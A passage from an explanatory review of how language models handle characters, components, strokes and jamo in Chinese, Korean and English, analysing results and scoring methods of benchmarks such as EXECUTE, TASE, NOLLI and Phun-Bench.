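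The Korean scores suggest that tokens are not the whole explanation. Korean tokens held 1.25 blocks on average, almost the same as in Chinese, yet Qwen 2.5 32B scored 26 to 34 points lower on the Korean edits. Korean words were more than twice as long as Chinese words, at 3.4 blocks. The average of 1.25 may also combine tokens that hold two or three blocks with tokens that hold a fragment of one, both of which make single blocks harder to edit. *EXECUTE*'s averages can't separate these possible causes.

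*EXECUTE* combines letter and word tasks in one score, so the overall averages understate these differences. Qwen 2.5 32B averaged 37.5% on the English letter edits and 94.8% on the Chinese character edits, but it did far better in English on word edits. These opposite gaps nearly cancel out, leaving the languages' overall scores within seven points of each other.

Which tasks are easy or hard also varies between languages. Edman and colleagues compared the scores of five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on the twelve tasks across languages. The correlation was 0.93 between Chinese and Japanese and 0.77 between English and Korean, but only 0.17 between English and Chinese, so a model's scores in English do little to predict which tasks will be hard for it in Chinese.

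Practice in one language may still help in others. *Bolmo* (2025) added character exercises, all in English, to the training of a byte-level model and reported large improvements on the multilingual *EXECUTE*.

The ranking of the languages reverses when English letters are compared with Chinese components and Korean jamo (letters) instead of whole characters and blocks. Qwen 2.5 32B spelled out 98.6% of English words, but named the jamo of only 57.4% of Korean blocks and the components of 16.4% of Chinese characters.

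Pairing English letters with Chinese components is also imperfect, because English has 26 letters written in a row, while Chinese has hundreds of components arranged in two dimensions. Spelling is also one of the easiest English tasks, and *EXECUTE* has no task in which a model inserts or swaps components, so there is no component score to compare with the 15.9% for inserting letters. Still, the two pairings show that Qwen 2.5 32B does worse in Chinese than in English when the Chinese unit is the component, but not when it is the character.

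In late 2026, a model again scored higher in Chinese than in English when the unit was the character. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, ran *EXECUTE* on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and it scored 81.6% in Chinese and 76.0% in English. They used 200 questions per task, so these scores are not directly comparable with those from 2025.

### How firm *TASE*'s order is

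In the five *TASE* tasks that treat items as wholes, the English items are words, which are convenient units because common words are usually single tokens with spaces between them. The Chinese items are characters, which a tokenizer may have merged into longer tokens. *EXECUTE*'s letter tasks are less convenient for English because a letter is usually only part of a token.

Several of the other tasks differ even more between languages:

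| *TASE* task | English | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine parts | join pieces of a word (*irrit*, *on*, *ati*) | join components into a character (亻, 乍) | join jamo into a block (ㅅ, ㅛ, ㄱ) |
| Solve a riddle | cryptic crossword clue | riddle about a character | initial consonants and a topic |
| Restore disguised text | a word | a sentence | a string of digits |

In the English combining task, the question already contains every letter of the answer, *irritation*, so the model only has to put the three pieces in order. In the Chinese task, 亻 and 乍 combine to form 作 ("do"), which does not appear in the question, so the model must already have learned which components make up 作.

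For the Korean restoration task, Zhao and colleagues disguised sequences of 4 to 13 digits instead of Korean text, because Korean has few look-alike characters. A model's score on this task counts towards its Korean average, although the task doesn't test how well the model handles Korean script. The Chinese version uses whole sentences in "Martian text", an internet style that replaces ordinary characters with rare or similar-looking ones.

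The choice of characters probably also makes the Korean questions harder. For the tasks on parts of characters in *TASE*, Zhao and colleagues used the 2,500 characters of a standard Chinese list but more than 4,000 Korean blocks, including some that appear in hardly any words, such as 홅. Kim and Jung found that GPT-4o's tokenizer has separate tokens for only 700 Korean blocks, so more than four fifths of the blocks on *TASE*'s list have no token of their own.

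The language of the instructions may also matter. On Edman and colleagues' Russian version of *CUTE*, models generally did better with English instructions than with Russian ones, even though the words to edit were Russian. *EXECUTE* also gives its instructions in English, but *TASE* gives them in Chinese and Korean. Some of the lost points could come from misunderstood instructions or from answers that the model did not mark as required. This might partly explain why Llama 3.3 scored only 7.0% in Chinese.

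Zhao and colleagues describe the order English, Chinese, Korean as consistent across all the models, but 18 of the 31 models in their table by language follow it.

Six models, all from Chinese companies, scored higher in Chinese than in English. DeepSeek-V3 scored 45.8% in Chinese and 39.1% in English. ByteDance's Doubao Pro scored 33.2% in Chinese and 18.4% in English, and the smaller Doubao Lite scored 29.9% and 14.3%. The other three are Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Qwen-Turbo, and dots.llm1 from the social media company Xiaohongshu.

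Another seven models score higher in Korean than in Chinese. They are Claude Sonnet 4 (29.3% in Korean, 21.3% in Chinese), two older Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3.3 and Yi-1.5 34B. Only Yi is from a Chinese company, and its two scores are just 0.3 points apart.

All 31 models score higher in English than in Korean, so that part of the ranking is reliable, at least for the questions in *TASE*. Where Chinese ranks depends heavily on who built the model.

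Zhao and colleagues give three reasons for their ranking: models see more English in training, tokenizers break up Chinese and Korean text, and the two scripts are more complex. The six Chinese models fit the first reason, since their developers probably used more Chinese text. But it doesn't hold in general, because on *EXECUTE* Llama 3.3 scored 96.4% in Amharic, which it had seen far less of than English. The second reason can't explain a gap as large as that of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which scored 47.7% in English and 32.5% in Chinese, because Qwen's tokenizer very rarely splits a Chinese character. A fourth possible reason is that the unit changes between languages. *TASE*'s published scores can't rule this out, because they give results by task and by language but not for each task in each language.

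### The human scores and the two averages

The human scores are a useful check on the questions. o3 scored higher than people on two of the ten tasks, although Zhao and colleagues call human performance the upper bound that models should aim for. It counted occurrences correctly 96.4% of the time, compared with 89.1% for people, who presumably lost their place in long texts. On riddles, o3 scored 52.2% and people scored 46.3%.

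The example riddles show why people did so badly. The answer to one English clue, "Fixing chain etc on wheel finally is complex (9)", is *technical*, an anagram of *chain etc* and the last letter of *wheel*. Many educated English speakers have never learned to solve such clues. A Korean riddle gives the topic "education" and the initials ㅅㅎ. Both 수학 ("mathematics") and 시험 ("exam") fit, but a person who thinks of the wrong one gets no credit. People score low on such questions because the questions are obscure or ambiguous, so a model's low score on them is weak evidence that it can't detect how words are written.

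The native speakers also scored about four points lower in Chinese than in the other two languages. Either the Chinese questions were harder or these three people were less careful. Zhao and colleagues checked statistically that 200 questions are a good substitute for the full set, but that check doesn't show whether three people are a good sample of readers.

*TASE*'s two main tables also give different averages for the same models. In the table by task, o3 averages 65.6% and humans 89.2%, a gap of about 24 points. In the table by language, o3 averages 74.6% and humans 90.2%, a gap of about 16 points. Comparing o3's average from one table with the human average from the other would misstate the gap.

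The scores suggest why the two averages differ. The first is the plain mean of the ten tasks. The second seems to leave out the dot-grid task, which mixes characters from many scripts and so belongs to no single language. It also seems to count the two double tasks, on length and on combining and splitting, twice each, which makes eleven scores. This calculation gives the published 90.23% for the people, but its 73.4% for o3 is about a point too low, so the published calculation must differ in some other small way. Leaving out the dot grids helps models far more than people, because o3 scored 27% on them and the people 96%.

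### Measuring a model's preference for a language

To express how much a model favours one language, Zhao and colleagues subtract the average of its scores in the other two languages. For English:

English advantage = English score − (Chinese score + Korean score) ÷ 2

o3 scores 86.71 in English, 69.12 in Chinese and 67.83 in Korean. Its English advantage is 18.2 points, the difference between its English score and the average of the other two (68.48). By the same measure, its Chinese score is 8.2 points below the average of English and Korean, and its Korean score is 10.1 points below the average of English and Chinese.

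Each advantage is one and a half times the difference between the model's score in that language and its average over all three, so the three advantages always add up to zero, apart from rounding. The formula therefore can't show whether a model is good or bad at a language in absolute terms. If somebody replaced the Chinese questions with harder ones, every model's English and Korean advantages would rise even though its English and Korean hadn't changed.

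Zero is also the wrong baseline if the questions are harder in one language than in another. By the same formula, the native speakers have a Chinese "advantage" of −4.0, so a model with −4.0 in Chinese is no more lopsided than they were.

The formula also measures the gap in points rather than proportions, so models with very different problems can get similar values. Llama 3.3's English advantage of +18.8 is almost the same as o3's, but Llama scored about three times as high in English as in the other two languages, while o3 scored only about a quarter higher. The measure is most useful for finding which language a model does best in. Doubao Lite's +17.4 for Chinese, for example, is hard to attribute to the questions, since most other models scored lower on the Chinese ones.

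### Why knowledge exams don't show these failures

Developers usually show how well a model handles a language with an exam. The best known is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which others have translated from English into many languages. CMMLU and KMMLU are similar exams written in Chinese and Korean that also cover local subjects. Zhao and colleagues list MMLU and CMMLU among the tests that don't directly examine any of *TASE*'s ten skills. *SyntaxBench* (2026), a newer set of letter tasks in English, makes the same point about standard benchmarks.

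The reason is that exam questions depend on what words mean. Suppose a history question concerns 晚清, the late Qing dynasty. To choose between A, B, C and D, the model has to connect the tokens for these characters with what it has read about nineteenth-century China. It doesn't need to know that 晚 has 日 on the left, or even that 晚清 has two characters.

Qwen3.8-27B is much better at answering exam questions in Chinese than at swapping two Chinese characters. Zhang and colleagues found that, with reasoning switched off, it correctly answered 88.1% of the questions in C-Eval, a Chinese exam similar to CMMLU, and 79.4% of a sample from MMLU-Pro, a harder English version of MMLU. The exams have different questions, so the higher C-Eval score doesn't mean the model knows more in Chinese. On *EXECUTE*, it swapped two Chinese characters correctly only 48.5% of the time.

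Zhang and colleagues also built a set of Chinese character tasks using sentences from C-Eval questions. The model scored between 6% and 23% on the tasks that involved counting characters, locating them or reversing their order. It usually answered the exam questions correctly but often miscounted how many times a character occurred in a sentence from the same exam.

Translating a test makes this problem worse, because a good translation keeps the meaning but replaces the writing, which is what a character-level test needs to measure. *NOLLI* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) directly compares English and Korean, with puzzles instead of exam questions. It tested 15 models on eight kinds of puzzle, such as Sudoku, using the same program and settings to generate both versions. Three models could solve almost nothing. For the other 12, the difference between the languages ranged from 2.7 points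 in favour of Korean to 5.0 in favour of English. Judged by these puzzles alone, the models seem to work equally well in both.

*NOLLI* also has a cipher puzzle, which can't be translated. The English version scrambles letters of the alphabet. The Korean version scrambles jamo, so the model has to take blocks apart, shift the letters and put new blocks together. Here the languages separate:

| Model | English cipher | Korean cipher |
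|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 95.3% | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.0% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 84.7% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 74.3% | 5.7% |

The English and Korean ciphers are different puzzles, and Choi and colleagues set their difficulty separately, so the gaps do not measure the effect of the script alone. But the Korean cipher was not harder for every model. Gemini 3 Flash, which they used to set the difficulty, scored 54.7% on it and 51.0% on the English one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored only 5.0 points lower in Korean than in English on the translated puzzles, but 68.7 points lower on the cipher. GPT-5.5 had almost no gap on either.

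## What models know about the parts, strokes and sounds of Chinese characters

Language models are far more accurate about how Chinese characters sound than about what they look like. By late 2024 the best models could give the pronunciation of nearly every common character. Models can often identify a character's dictionary radical, but in the tests so far most could rarely list all its components or count its strokes correctly.

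### Recognising one component

On the Chinese sub-character tasks in *EXECUTE*, Edman and colleagues found that models did far better at saying whether a character contains a given component than at listing its components or naming the character that a set of components forms. The table includes the best score on each task among the eleven models.

| Model | Does it contain this component? | List the components | Name the character |
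|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 81.1% | 0.0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 78.8% | 16.4% | 22.8% |
| Mistral 24B | 74.5% | 3.5% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72.9% | 1.8% | 11.9% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 55.4% | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The yes/no scores are higher partly because guessing earns about half the points. Gemma 2 9B would score 81.1% if it could answer about 62% of the questions and guessed on the rest, getting half of those right. By the same calculation, Aya Expanse 8B could answer only 11%. This assumes that "yes" is right half the time, as it is in the worked examples given to the models.

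Partial knowledge is also enough to answer a yes/no question about a character's components. 樟 ("camphor tree") consists of 木 ("tree") and 章 ("chapter"). A model can guess from the meaning of 樟 alone that it contains 木. Edman and colleagues expect 章 to be harder to find because its meaning is unrelated to camphor trees, although a model might still guess it from the sound, since both characters are pronounced *zhāng*. To list the components, a model has to produce both 木 and 章 and nothing else.

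But partial knowledge of components can't fully explain Gemma's scores. If it knew 62% of the components and each character had two, it should have listed both for almost 40% of the characters, but it scored 0.0%. Either it answered the yes/no questions mostly from meaning, or it knew some of the components but listed them in a way that was marked wrong.

*The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026), a competition for small models trained on a limited amount of Chinese text, avoids some of these problems. Each question pairs two nearly identical statements, one true and one false, and a model passes if it assigns the true one a higher probability. The model doesn't have to write an answer in the right form, and a tendency to say yes doesn't help it. The components tested also occur at least 50 times in the training text, so rarity is a less likely explanation for failure.

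Multiple-choice questions can hide differences between models. *Evaluating the Rich Semantic Capabilities of Chinese Characters in Large Language Models* (Yu, Dong and He, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and nine open Chinese models with 6 to 14 billion parameters. When asked which of four components belongs to a character, the models averaged 49.3%, against 25% for guessing, and GPT-3.5, Qwen-7B and ChatGLM3-6B all scored between 43% and 60%. When these three were asked for the components without any options, their F-scores were 56.5%, 20.0% and 14.8%, respectively. The two Chinese models could often recognise a component that they couldn't supply.

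### The first component and the others

Wu and colleagues asked models to list a character's components from top to bottom, left to right and outside to inside, and scored each position separately. Claude 3, from February 2024, named the first component correctly 70.0% of the time, the second 5.6% and the third 0.4%. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 57.9%, 6.3% and 0.2%.

Wu and colleagues suggest that models connect the first component with the character's meaning, as with the plant marker 艹 in 花 ("flower"). A model that has learned dictionary radicals but no other components would produce the same pattern, because the radical often comes first.

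Yu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They asked for the radicals of all 6,763 characters in GB2312, a Chinese national standard from 1980. The ten models averaged 49.6%, higher than on the other three kinds of fact tested with the full set, and GPT-3.5 scored 74.8%.

But a character's meaning is an unreliable guide to its components. The radical of 况 ("situation") is 冫, which relates to cold water, because 况 originally meant "cold water". In a sample of 100 characters, Wu and colleagues found 12 in which no component gave a clue to the meaning or pronunciation.

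Two features of their test probably make the models look worse than they are on ordinary text. More than a third of the characters in the collection are hardly ever used. Models may also lose marks for splitting characters too far, for example by dividing the 化 in 花. However, Wu and colleagues asked every question five times and reported the best run, which makes the scores slightly too high.

Naming a character from its components looks easier for models than listing the components, but much of the difference may be because Wu and colleagues used more common characters for the naming task. GPT-4 named 38.8% of them correctly. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5, which means training it further on examples of the task, raised its score from 17.5% to 71.7%.

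Newer models do much better with components. In *TASE*, Zhao and colleagues report that o3 scored 85.2% on splitting and joining combined, compared with 52.4% for GPT-4o, 20.5% for Qwen 2.5 32B and 97.6% for people. These figures are averages over all three languages, so o3 may have done worse on the Chinese part alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model at counting components, letters and jamo, with 77.7%, while people scored 98.2%.

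In *AncientBench* (2025), people generally scored more than 30% higher than language models on questions about the forms and pronunciations of ancient Chinese characters. The models did better when a question gave context, which let them work out a meaning without knowing the character.

### Layout

A character's layout is how its components fit together, for example side by side or one above the other. Wu and colleagues asked models to choose a character's layout from eight options. GPT-4 reached an F-score of 35.4 out of 100, or 45.3 when given worked examples. No model given only text beat 52.9, the score for always choosing the most common layout.

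The models may still have known something about layout, because a model that tries to tell eight layouts apart and often fails can score lower than one that always gives the same answer. Yu and colleagues noticed this problem when they designed their questions. About 83% of their characters are either left-right or top-bottom, and small models usually gave only those two answers unless the prompt listed the others. They therefore listed every layout, and the models averaged 36.4%.

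A model can also infer something about a character's layout from a code that represents the character. Wu and colleagues replaced each character with a code and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to identify the layout. It was right 43.8% of the time when the code described the strokes, 39.8% when it was the Unicode number, and only 13.9% when it was the pronunciation.

Unicode numbers work nearly as well as strokes because they follow dictionary order. For example, most characters listed under 亻 have it on the left and something else on the right. A model that learned this could often get the layout right without knowing the character's other parts. Byte fragments of characters contain some of the same information.

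### Strokes

The ten models tested by Yu and colleagues did worst at counting strokes, giving the right number for 12.0% of characters on average. The best model, Qwen-14B, was right for 34.2%, and the worst for 2.9%. Edman and colleagues considered including a task on splitting characters into strokes in *EXECUTE*, but models did very poorly in their first trials.

Models are better at estimating a character's stroke count than at giving it exactly. Wu and colleagues found that Claude 3 was off by 1.3 strokes on average and GPT-4 by 2.0, while always giving the most common count would have been off by 3.1. The models can therefore roughly estimate how complicated a character is, but a test that accepts only the exact number marks an answer wrong even if it is off by one stroke.

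Wu and colleagues also compare Claude 3's mean squared error of 7.78 with the average of 11.5 strokes per character, and conclude that the model has a general understanding of stroke count. This comparison doesn't make sense because one figure is in squared strokes and the other is in strokes. A better baseline is always giving the most common stroke count, which produces a squared error of 15.72. Claude 3's error is about half that, so the conclusion still holds.

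People who don't remember how many strokes a character has can write it and count, or add up the strokes in its components. For example, 花 has seven strokes, three in 艹 and four in 化. A model could also add up the strokes, but it would need to know every component and its stroke count, and the results on second and third components suggest that it usually doesn't.

Stroke order is even harder. Chinese dictionaries group strokes into five basic types, such as horizontal and vertical. GPT-4 named the type of the first stroke correctly 27.0% of the time, worse than always naming the most common type (31.8%). The models did no better on the second stroke. In *CNM-BERT* (2026), a small model that receives pictures of characters does best on strokes but trails on components and layout.

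### The language of the question

How well a model does also depends on the language of the question. Yu and colleagues translated their questions into English and gave them to three of the models again. GPT-3.5's score on stroke counts more than doubled:

| Subject | GPT-3.5, asked in Chinese | GPT-3.5, asked in English | Qwen-7B, asked in Chinese | Qwen-7B, asked in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
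| Radical | 74.8% | 89.4% | 60.5% | 53.9% |
| Pronunciation | 49.6% | 83.1% | 66.9% | 67.0% |
| Layout | 56.3% | 48.8% | 26.7% | 7.3% |
| Stroke count | 19.6% | 41.2% | 11.6% | 9.6% |

The Chinese and English prompts covered the same characters, so GPT-3.5 must have learned many of the facts it got wrong when asked in Chinese. The researchers found that it did worse on pronunciation in Chinese because it often added readings that don't exist, which it didn't do in English.

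Asking in English does not generally improve results. Qwen-7B, which Alibaba trained on more Chinese, scored slightly lower in English on most subjects and lost nearly its whole score on layout. Yu and colleagues think each model does best in the language it was trained on most. That seems plausible, but it doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 also did worse on layout in English. All three models may have had little training on the English names for layouts, because few English texts discuss them.

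### Text and image input

A picture of a character shows all its components and strokes, so a model that can process images should have a big advantage. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving several models images of the characters in a standard font. The results were mixed:

| Model and input | First component | Second component | Layout (F-score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3, text | 70.0% | 5.6% | 23.7 |
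| Claude 3, image | 8.8% | 0.6% | 23.7 |
| GPT-4, text | 57.9% | 6.3% | 35.4 |
| GPT-4, image | 10.2% | 0.4% | 23.3 |
| Ernie-4, image | 41.0% | 34.2% | 54.3 |

Baidu's Ernie-4 seems to have used the image. It identified the second component almost as often as the first, as one would expect if it processed the whole character. But Wu and colleagues had to test it by hand on only 100 characters, so its scores are less certain than the other models'.

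Claude 3 and GPT-4 got much worse at naming components when they received an image, but the image itself may not be the cause. GPT-3.5's score for first components fell just as steeply, from 52.1% to 5.2%, when the researchers asked it to reason step by step without an image. The researchers let models answer freely and used GPT-3.5 to extract the answers, so some of these drops may come from the prompts or the extraction. Claude 3's layout score is the same to two decimal places with and without an image, which could be a copying error.

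When reading images, Ernie-4 and Kimi, another Chinese model, misread dense characters as more common ones that look similar, confused characters that differ by one stroke, and sometimes took one component for the whole character. PIXEL, a small model that processes all text as images, scored 84.6 on layout after fine-tuning, so a picture does contain enough information for that task.

### Reasoning about components in the question

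A model may fail on a character because it doesn't know the components or because it can't reason about them. Yu and colleagues tried to separate these causes by putting the components in the question. One question describes a character with 亻 on the left and 二 on the right and asks for its layout. Others ask for the radical of a described character, or for its most likely syllable given the part that indicates meaning and the part that indicates sound. Some of the described characters don't exist, so a model can't answer questions about them from memory.

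| Model | Layout | Radical | Syllable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 31.7% | 41.5% | 0.3% |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 48.0% | 78.1% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 86.8% | 61.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96.0% | 83.8% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 98.6% | 85.0% | 93.9% |

The three larger models made almost no errors on layout, but the question practically contains the answer. It includes the words "left" and "right", and the Chinese name of the layout, 左右结构, means "left-right structure". The scores therefore show that these models can interpret the terms, but not that they can recall the layout of any real character.

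The syllable question tests a rule in the same way. For a character with 木 as its meaning part and 直 (*zhí*) as its sound part, the expected answer is *zhi*. That is correct for 植 ("to plant"), but characters are often pronounced differently from their sound parts. For example, the sound part of 江 (*jiāng*, "river") is 工 (*gōng*). A model could therefore apply the rule perfectly and still give the wrong syllable for many characters.

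The large models answered only the reasoning questions, so the 98% on layout here can't be fairly compared with the 36% when models had to remember it, and the gap doesn't show that models reason well but lack the facts. Among the smaller models that answered both kinds of question, the results were mixed. ChatGLM3-6B did better on radicals when the question named the components (78.1%, up from 36.5%), while GPT-3.5 did worse (41.5%, down from 74.8%). GPT-3.5's 0.3% on syllables is so low that it probably misunderstood what kind of answer was expected.

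### Whether components help with other tasks

Wu and colleagues also tested whether knowing a character's components helps a model understand Chinese text. In their main experiment, a model had to identify the part of speech of the middle word in a five-word passage. They compared an ordinary prompt with one that told the model to first split unfamiliar words into components and another that supplied the correct components.

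Supplying the components improved the scores of all seven models on all three collections of sentences, one of which consisted of Tang dynasty poems. The gains were largest for weak models. On one collection, GPT-3.5 improved from 62.6 to 73.5 and GPT-4 only from 76.2 to 77.4. On another, Ernie-Lite, a small model from Baidu, fell from 27.1 to 25.0 when it had to find the components itself, apparently because it got them wrong. It scored 32.7 when the prompt supplied them.

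The components may not explain all of the improvement. The prompt that supplied them also included a hint that complex characters tend to be nouns and simple ones tend to be particles or conjunctions, which is useful even to a model that ignores the components. Wu and colleagues examined 1,000 of GPT-3.5's answers and found that it used the components in only 123, of which about 81 were right. Overall, it got about 84 more answers right than with the ordinary prompt. This is consistent with the components helping, but a prompt with the same hint and no components would be a better test.

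The method was less reliable on tasks with whole sentences, where the models had to find the components themselves. GPT-4 improved by 2.0 points at finding the names of people, places and organisations in newspaper text, while Qwen 72B lost 3.1. When the models divided sentences into words, most scores changed by less than three points. Models often answered that a sentence contained no unfamiliar words and skipped the step with the components.

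### Pronunciation

Models that can't take a character apart can usually still pronounce it. In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) asked models for the pinyin (the standard spelling of Chinese sounds in Latin letters) of characters with only one reading. GPT-4o scored 100% on the most common characters, 99.0% on less common ones and 74.8% on those used mainly in names and technical terms. On the same three groups, three Chinese university students scored 98%, 72% and 46%.

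These scores are much higher than the 40.8% average for pronunciation in Yu and colleagues' study. That study tested older models, and its questions were harder because some characters had several readings and the models had to give all of them. Some models also left out the tone, which counted as an error.

It makes sense that text teaches a model more about how characters are pronounced than about their form. Dictionaries and textbooks print pinyin next to characters, so a model can learn to match the two the way it learns a translation. Writers rarely describe a character's form in words because readers can see it on the page.

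Knowing how characters sound is not the same as being able to use the sounds. In another task, Yue and colleagues took well-known four-character idioms and replaced every character with a different one that sounds the same. 人杰地灵, an idiom about a place that produces outstanding people, became the meaningless 仁截帝聆. A Chinese speaker who reads this aloud hears the idiom at once, and the students got nearly all of them right. The models had more difficulty, even though they could do each half of the task separately:

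| Model | From false characters to idiom | From false characters to pinyin | From pinyin to idiom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 35.1% | 95.5% | 95.4% |
| GPT-4o | 61.8% | 99.6% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.4% | 100% | 99.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 100% | 100% |

If GPT-4o had first written the pinyin and then looked for the idiom, it should have succeeded about 94% of the time (99.6% of 94.6%), but it succeeded 61.8% of the time when it had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, often uses the pinyin as an intermediate step, and it nearly matched the students.

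Yue and colleagues conclude that models have no strong direct link between characters that sound alike and have to go through the pronunciation to get from one to the other. The scores support this, but going from pronunciation to characters may be easier than it looks. Dictionaries list idioms with their pinyin, so a model may remember which idiom belongs to a given pinyin spelling, while the version with false characters is new to it.

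Rhyme gave similar results. GPT-4o wrote a sentence that rhymed with a given line 82.7% of the time, but only 7.2% of the time when the last two syllables had to rhyme. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.0% and 84.8% on the same two tasks. A common reason the reasoning models failed was that they picked the wrong character as the last or second-to-last in the sentence, which is unrelated to knowing how characters sound.

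Learning from speech doesn't seem to help models with the form of characters. In *VocalBench-zh* (2025), a test of models that hold spoken conversations in Mandarin, every model failed most of the questions about characters' components and structure.

### Correcting look-alike characters

Spelling correction is a practical task in which both sound and form matter. Suppose somebody writes 拔打电话, with 拔 ("pull out"), instead of 拨打电话 ("dial a phone number"). A program has to detect that 拔 doesn't fit and choose a replacement. Several characters would make sense there, but 拨 is the best choice because it looks almost the same as 拔.

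*Mixture of Small and Large Models for Chinese Spelling Check* (2025) reports that large language models still correct Chinese spelling errors less well than much smaller models fine-tuned for the job. The small models are more precise and the large ones write more fluently, so the study combines them by letting the small model's probabilities influence which characters the large model writes. Other researchers keep the large model but favour replacements that sound or look like the original character, using hand-written similarity rules.

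Weak spelling correction is only indirect evidence that models lack information about how characters look, because a fluent model may also lose points for rewriting correct parts of a sentence. The *TASE* task of restoring disguised text depends more directly on the characters' appearance. Averaged across the Chinese, English and Korean versions of this task, o3 scored 48.9% and people scored 85.9%.

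Models have a related problem when they read handwriting. *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding* (Li, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models on images of handwritten Chinese sentences, some of which contained characters that don't exist, such as one with a missing stroke. Most models did extremely poorly at finding the false characters. Their most common mistake was to read a false character as the real one it most resembled, without mentioning that anything was wrong.

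This is helpful for somebody who only wants to know what a note says, but it makes the model nearly useless for a teacher marking a pupil's handwriting, because the error has disappeared before the model starts looking for it. Li and colleagues found that misreadings also spoiled the corrections. After misreading one character, a model sometimes continued with a fluent phrase unrelated to what the person had written.

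## What models know about the letters inside Korean syllables

A short program can split any Korean syllable block into its letters, called jamo, without error, because Unicode numbers the blocks by a fixed formula. Language models do much worse. In *EXECUTE*, Edman and colleagues asked eleven open models for the jamo in blocks such as 둘. The best model, Mistral 24B, answered correctly 66.4% of the time, compared with 99.0% when it was asked to spell out English words.

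The formula is little help to a model, because the model receives token numbers instead of code points. To use the formula, it would first have to remember the code point of each block, and a model that can learn thousands of code points could just as well learn the letters in each block directly.

### Splitting and building blocks

*EXECUTE* has three jamo tasks. The table sets six of the models' scores beside their scores for spelling English words.

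| Model | List the jamo | Build the block | Does it contain this jamo? | Spell an English word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 24B | 66.4% | 51.5% | 88.7% | 99.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 65.3% | 63.9% | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 57.4% | 42.2% | 93.4% | 98.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.8% | 24.5% | 87.5% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% | 41.7% | 92.1% | 98.7% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 7.5% | 24.7% | 63.7% | 96.7% |

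A model has to get every letter right to score on the first task. If Mistral's mistakes were independent and every block had three letters, its score of 66.4% would mean it got about 87% of the letters right. That is still far worse than in English, where a score of 99.0% on words of about four letters means almost no wrong letters.

On the yes/no task, however, nine of the eleven models did better in Korean than in English. Gemma 2 27B scored 96.6% when asked whether a block contains a certain jamo, but only 69.5% when asked whether an English word contains a certain letter. A likely reason is that a block has only two or three letters to check.

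Gemma's yes/no score also seems too high to be consistent with its other scores. After correcting for lucky guesses, the score implies that Gemma could answer about 93% of the questions. If it identified each letter that reliably, it should list all three letters of a block correctly about 80% of the time, but it did so 65.3% of the time.

Llama 3.1 70B correctly split twice as many syllable blocks into letters as the 8B version, but correctly built far fewer blocks from letters. Anyone who knows how blocks work can do both, so these models probably learned many separate facts about blocks rather than a general rule.

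Korean scores are still much higher than Chinese ones. The best model listed the components of only 16.4% of Chinese characters. Edman and colleagues suggest that Hangul's structure is simpler, or that training text more often shows Korean blocks split into their letters. The first explanation is plausible in one respect, because a model that learns to recognise ㄷ in some of the 588 blocks that begin with it may also recognise it in the rest. A Chinese component such as 免 appears in far fewer characters. *EXECUTE* doesn't test either explanation.

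### Two worked examples

Zhao and colleagues include both directions in the Korean part of *TASE*. In one question, the model must list the letters of 쇽: the initial consonant ㅅ at the top, the vowel ㅛ beneath it and the final consonant ㄱ at the bottom.

Another question asks the model to combine ㅆ, ㅗ and ㄹ. A syllable block starts with a consonant followed by a vowel, so ㅆ goes at the top, ㅗ below it and ㄹ at the bottom, which makes 쏠. Claude Opus 4 worked through these positions and answered correctly. ByteDance's Doubao Lite replied that the letters can't combine because all three are consonants, but ㅗ is a vowel.

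The building task may be hard to score fairly. According to *TASE*'s description, the program shuffles the letters before presenting them, and two consonants and a vowel can usually form two different blocks. For example, ㅆ, ㅗ and ㄹ can form either 쏠 or 롰. No ordinary word uses 롰, but Unicode includes it, and a model that gave it as an answer would have followed the rules of the script.

*EXECUTE* reports scores but not the models' wrong answers, so it can't show whether models tend to drop final consonants or confuse similar vowels. The best clue is still a 2024 example in which GPT-4 tried to find ㄴ in a common greeting. It found the letter at the bottom of syllable blocks but missed it at the top.

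Models do even worse at recognizing the blocks by shape. When Zhao and colleagues drew characters as grids of ones and zeros, the models named the right Korean block 0.1% of the time on average, compared with 1.8% for Chinese characters and 27.7% for digits.

The best models of 2026 are probably much better at handling jamo, since GPT-5.5 did almost as well on *NOLLI*'s jamo cipher as on the English one. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved hardly any of the Korean ciphers.

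### How a Korean keyboard produces errors

In everyday life, the letters inside blocks matter most when people type. On the standard Korean keyboard, Dubeolsik, each key types one jamo, and software joins the jamo into blocks. Typing 감 takes three keystrokes, ㄱ, ㅏ and ㅁ, and a slip on any of them changes the letters inside the block.

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Lee and Lee (2026) tested how five kinds of typo affect language models and sorted a collection of real Korean input errors into the same five kinds. The last column shows each kind's share of the keyboard errors. The shares add up to more than 100% because one error can belong to several kinds.

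| Error | Example | Share of real keyboard errors |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution (a neighbouring key) | 감기 ("a cold") → 검기 | 39.5% |
| Dropped final consonant | 감기 → 가기 | 19.6% |
| Repetition | 나사 ("screw") → 나ㅅ사 | 12.9% |
| Transposition | 감기 → ㄱㅁㅏ기 | 3.9% |
| Missing space | 한국 사회 ("Korean society") → 한국사회 | 43.5% |

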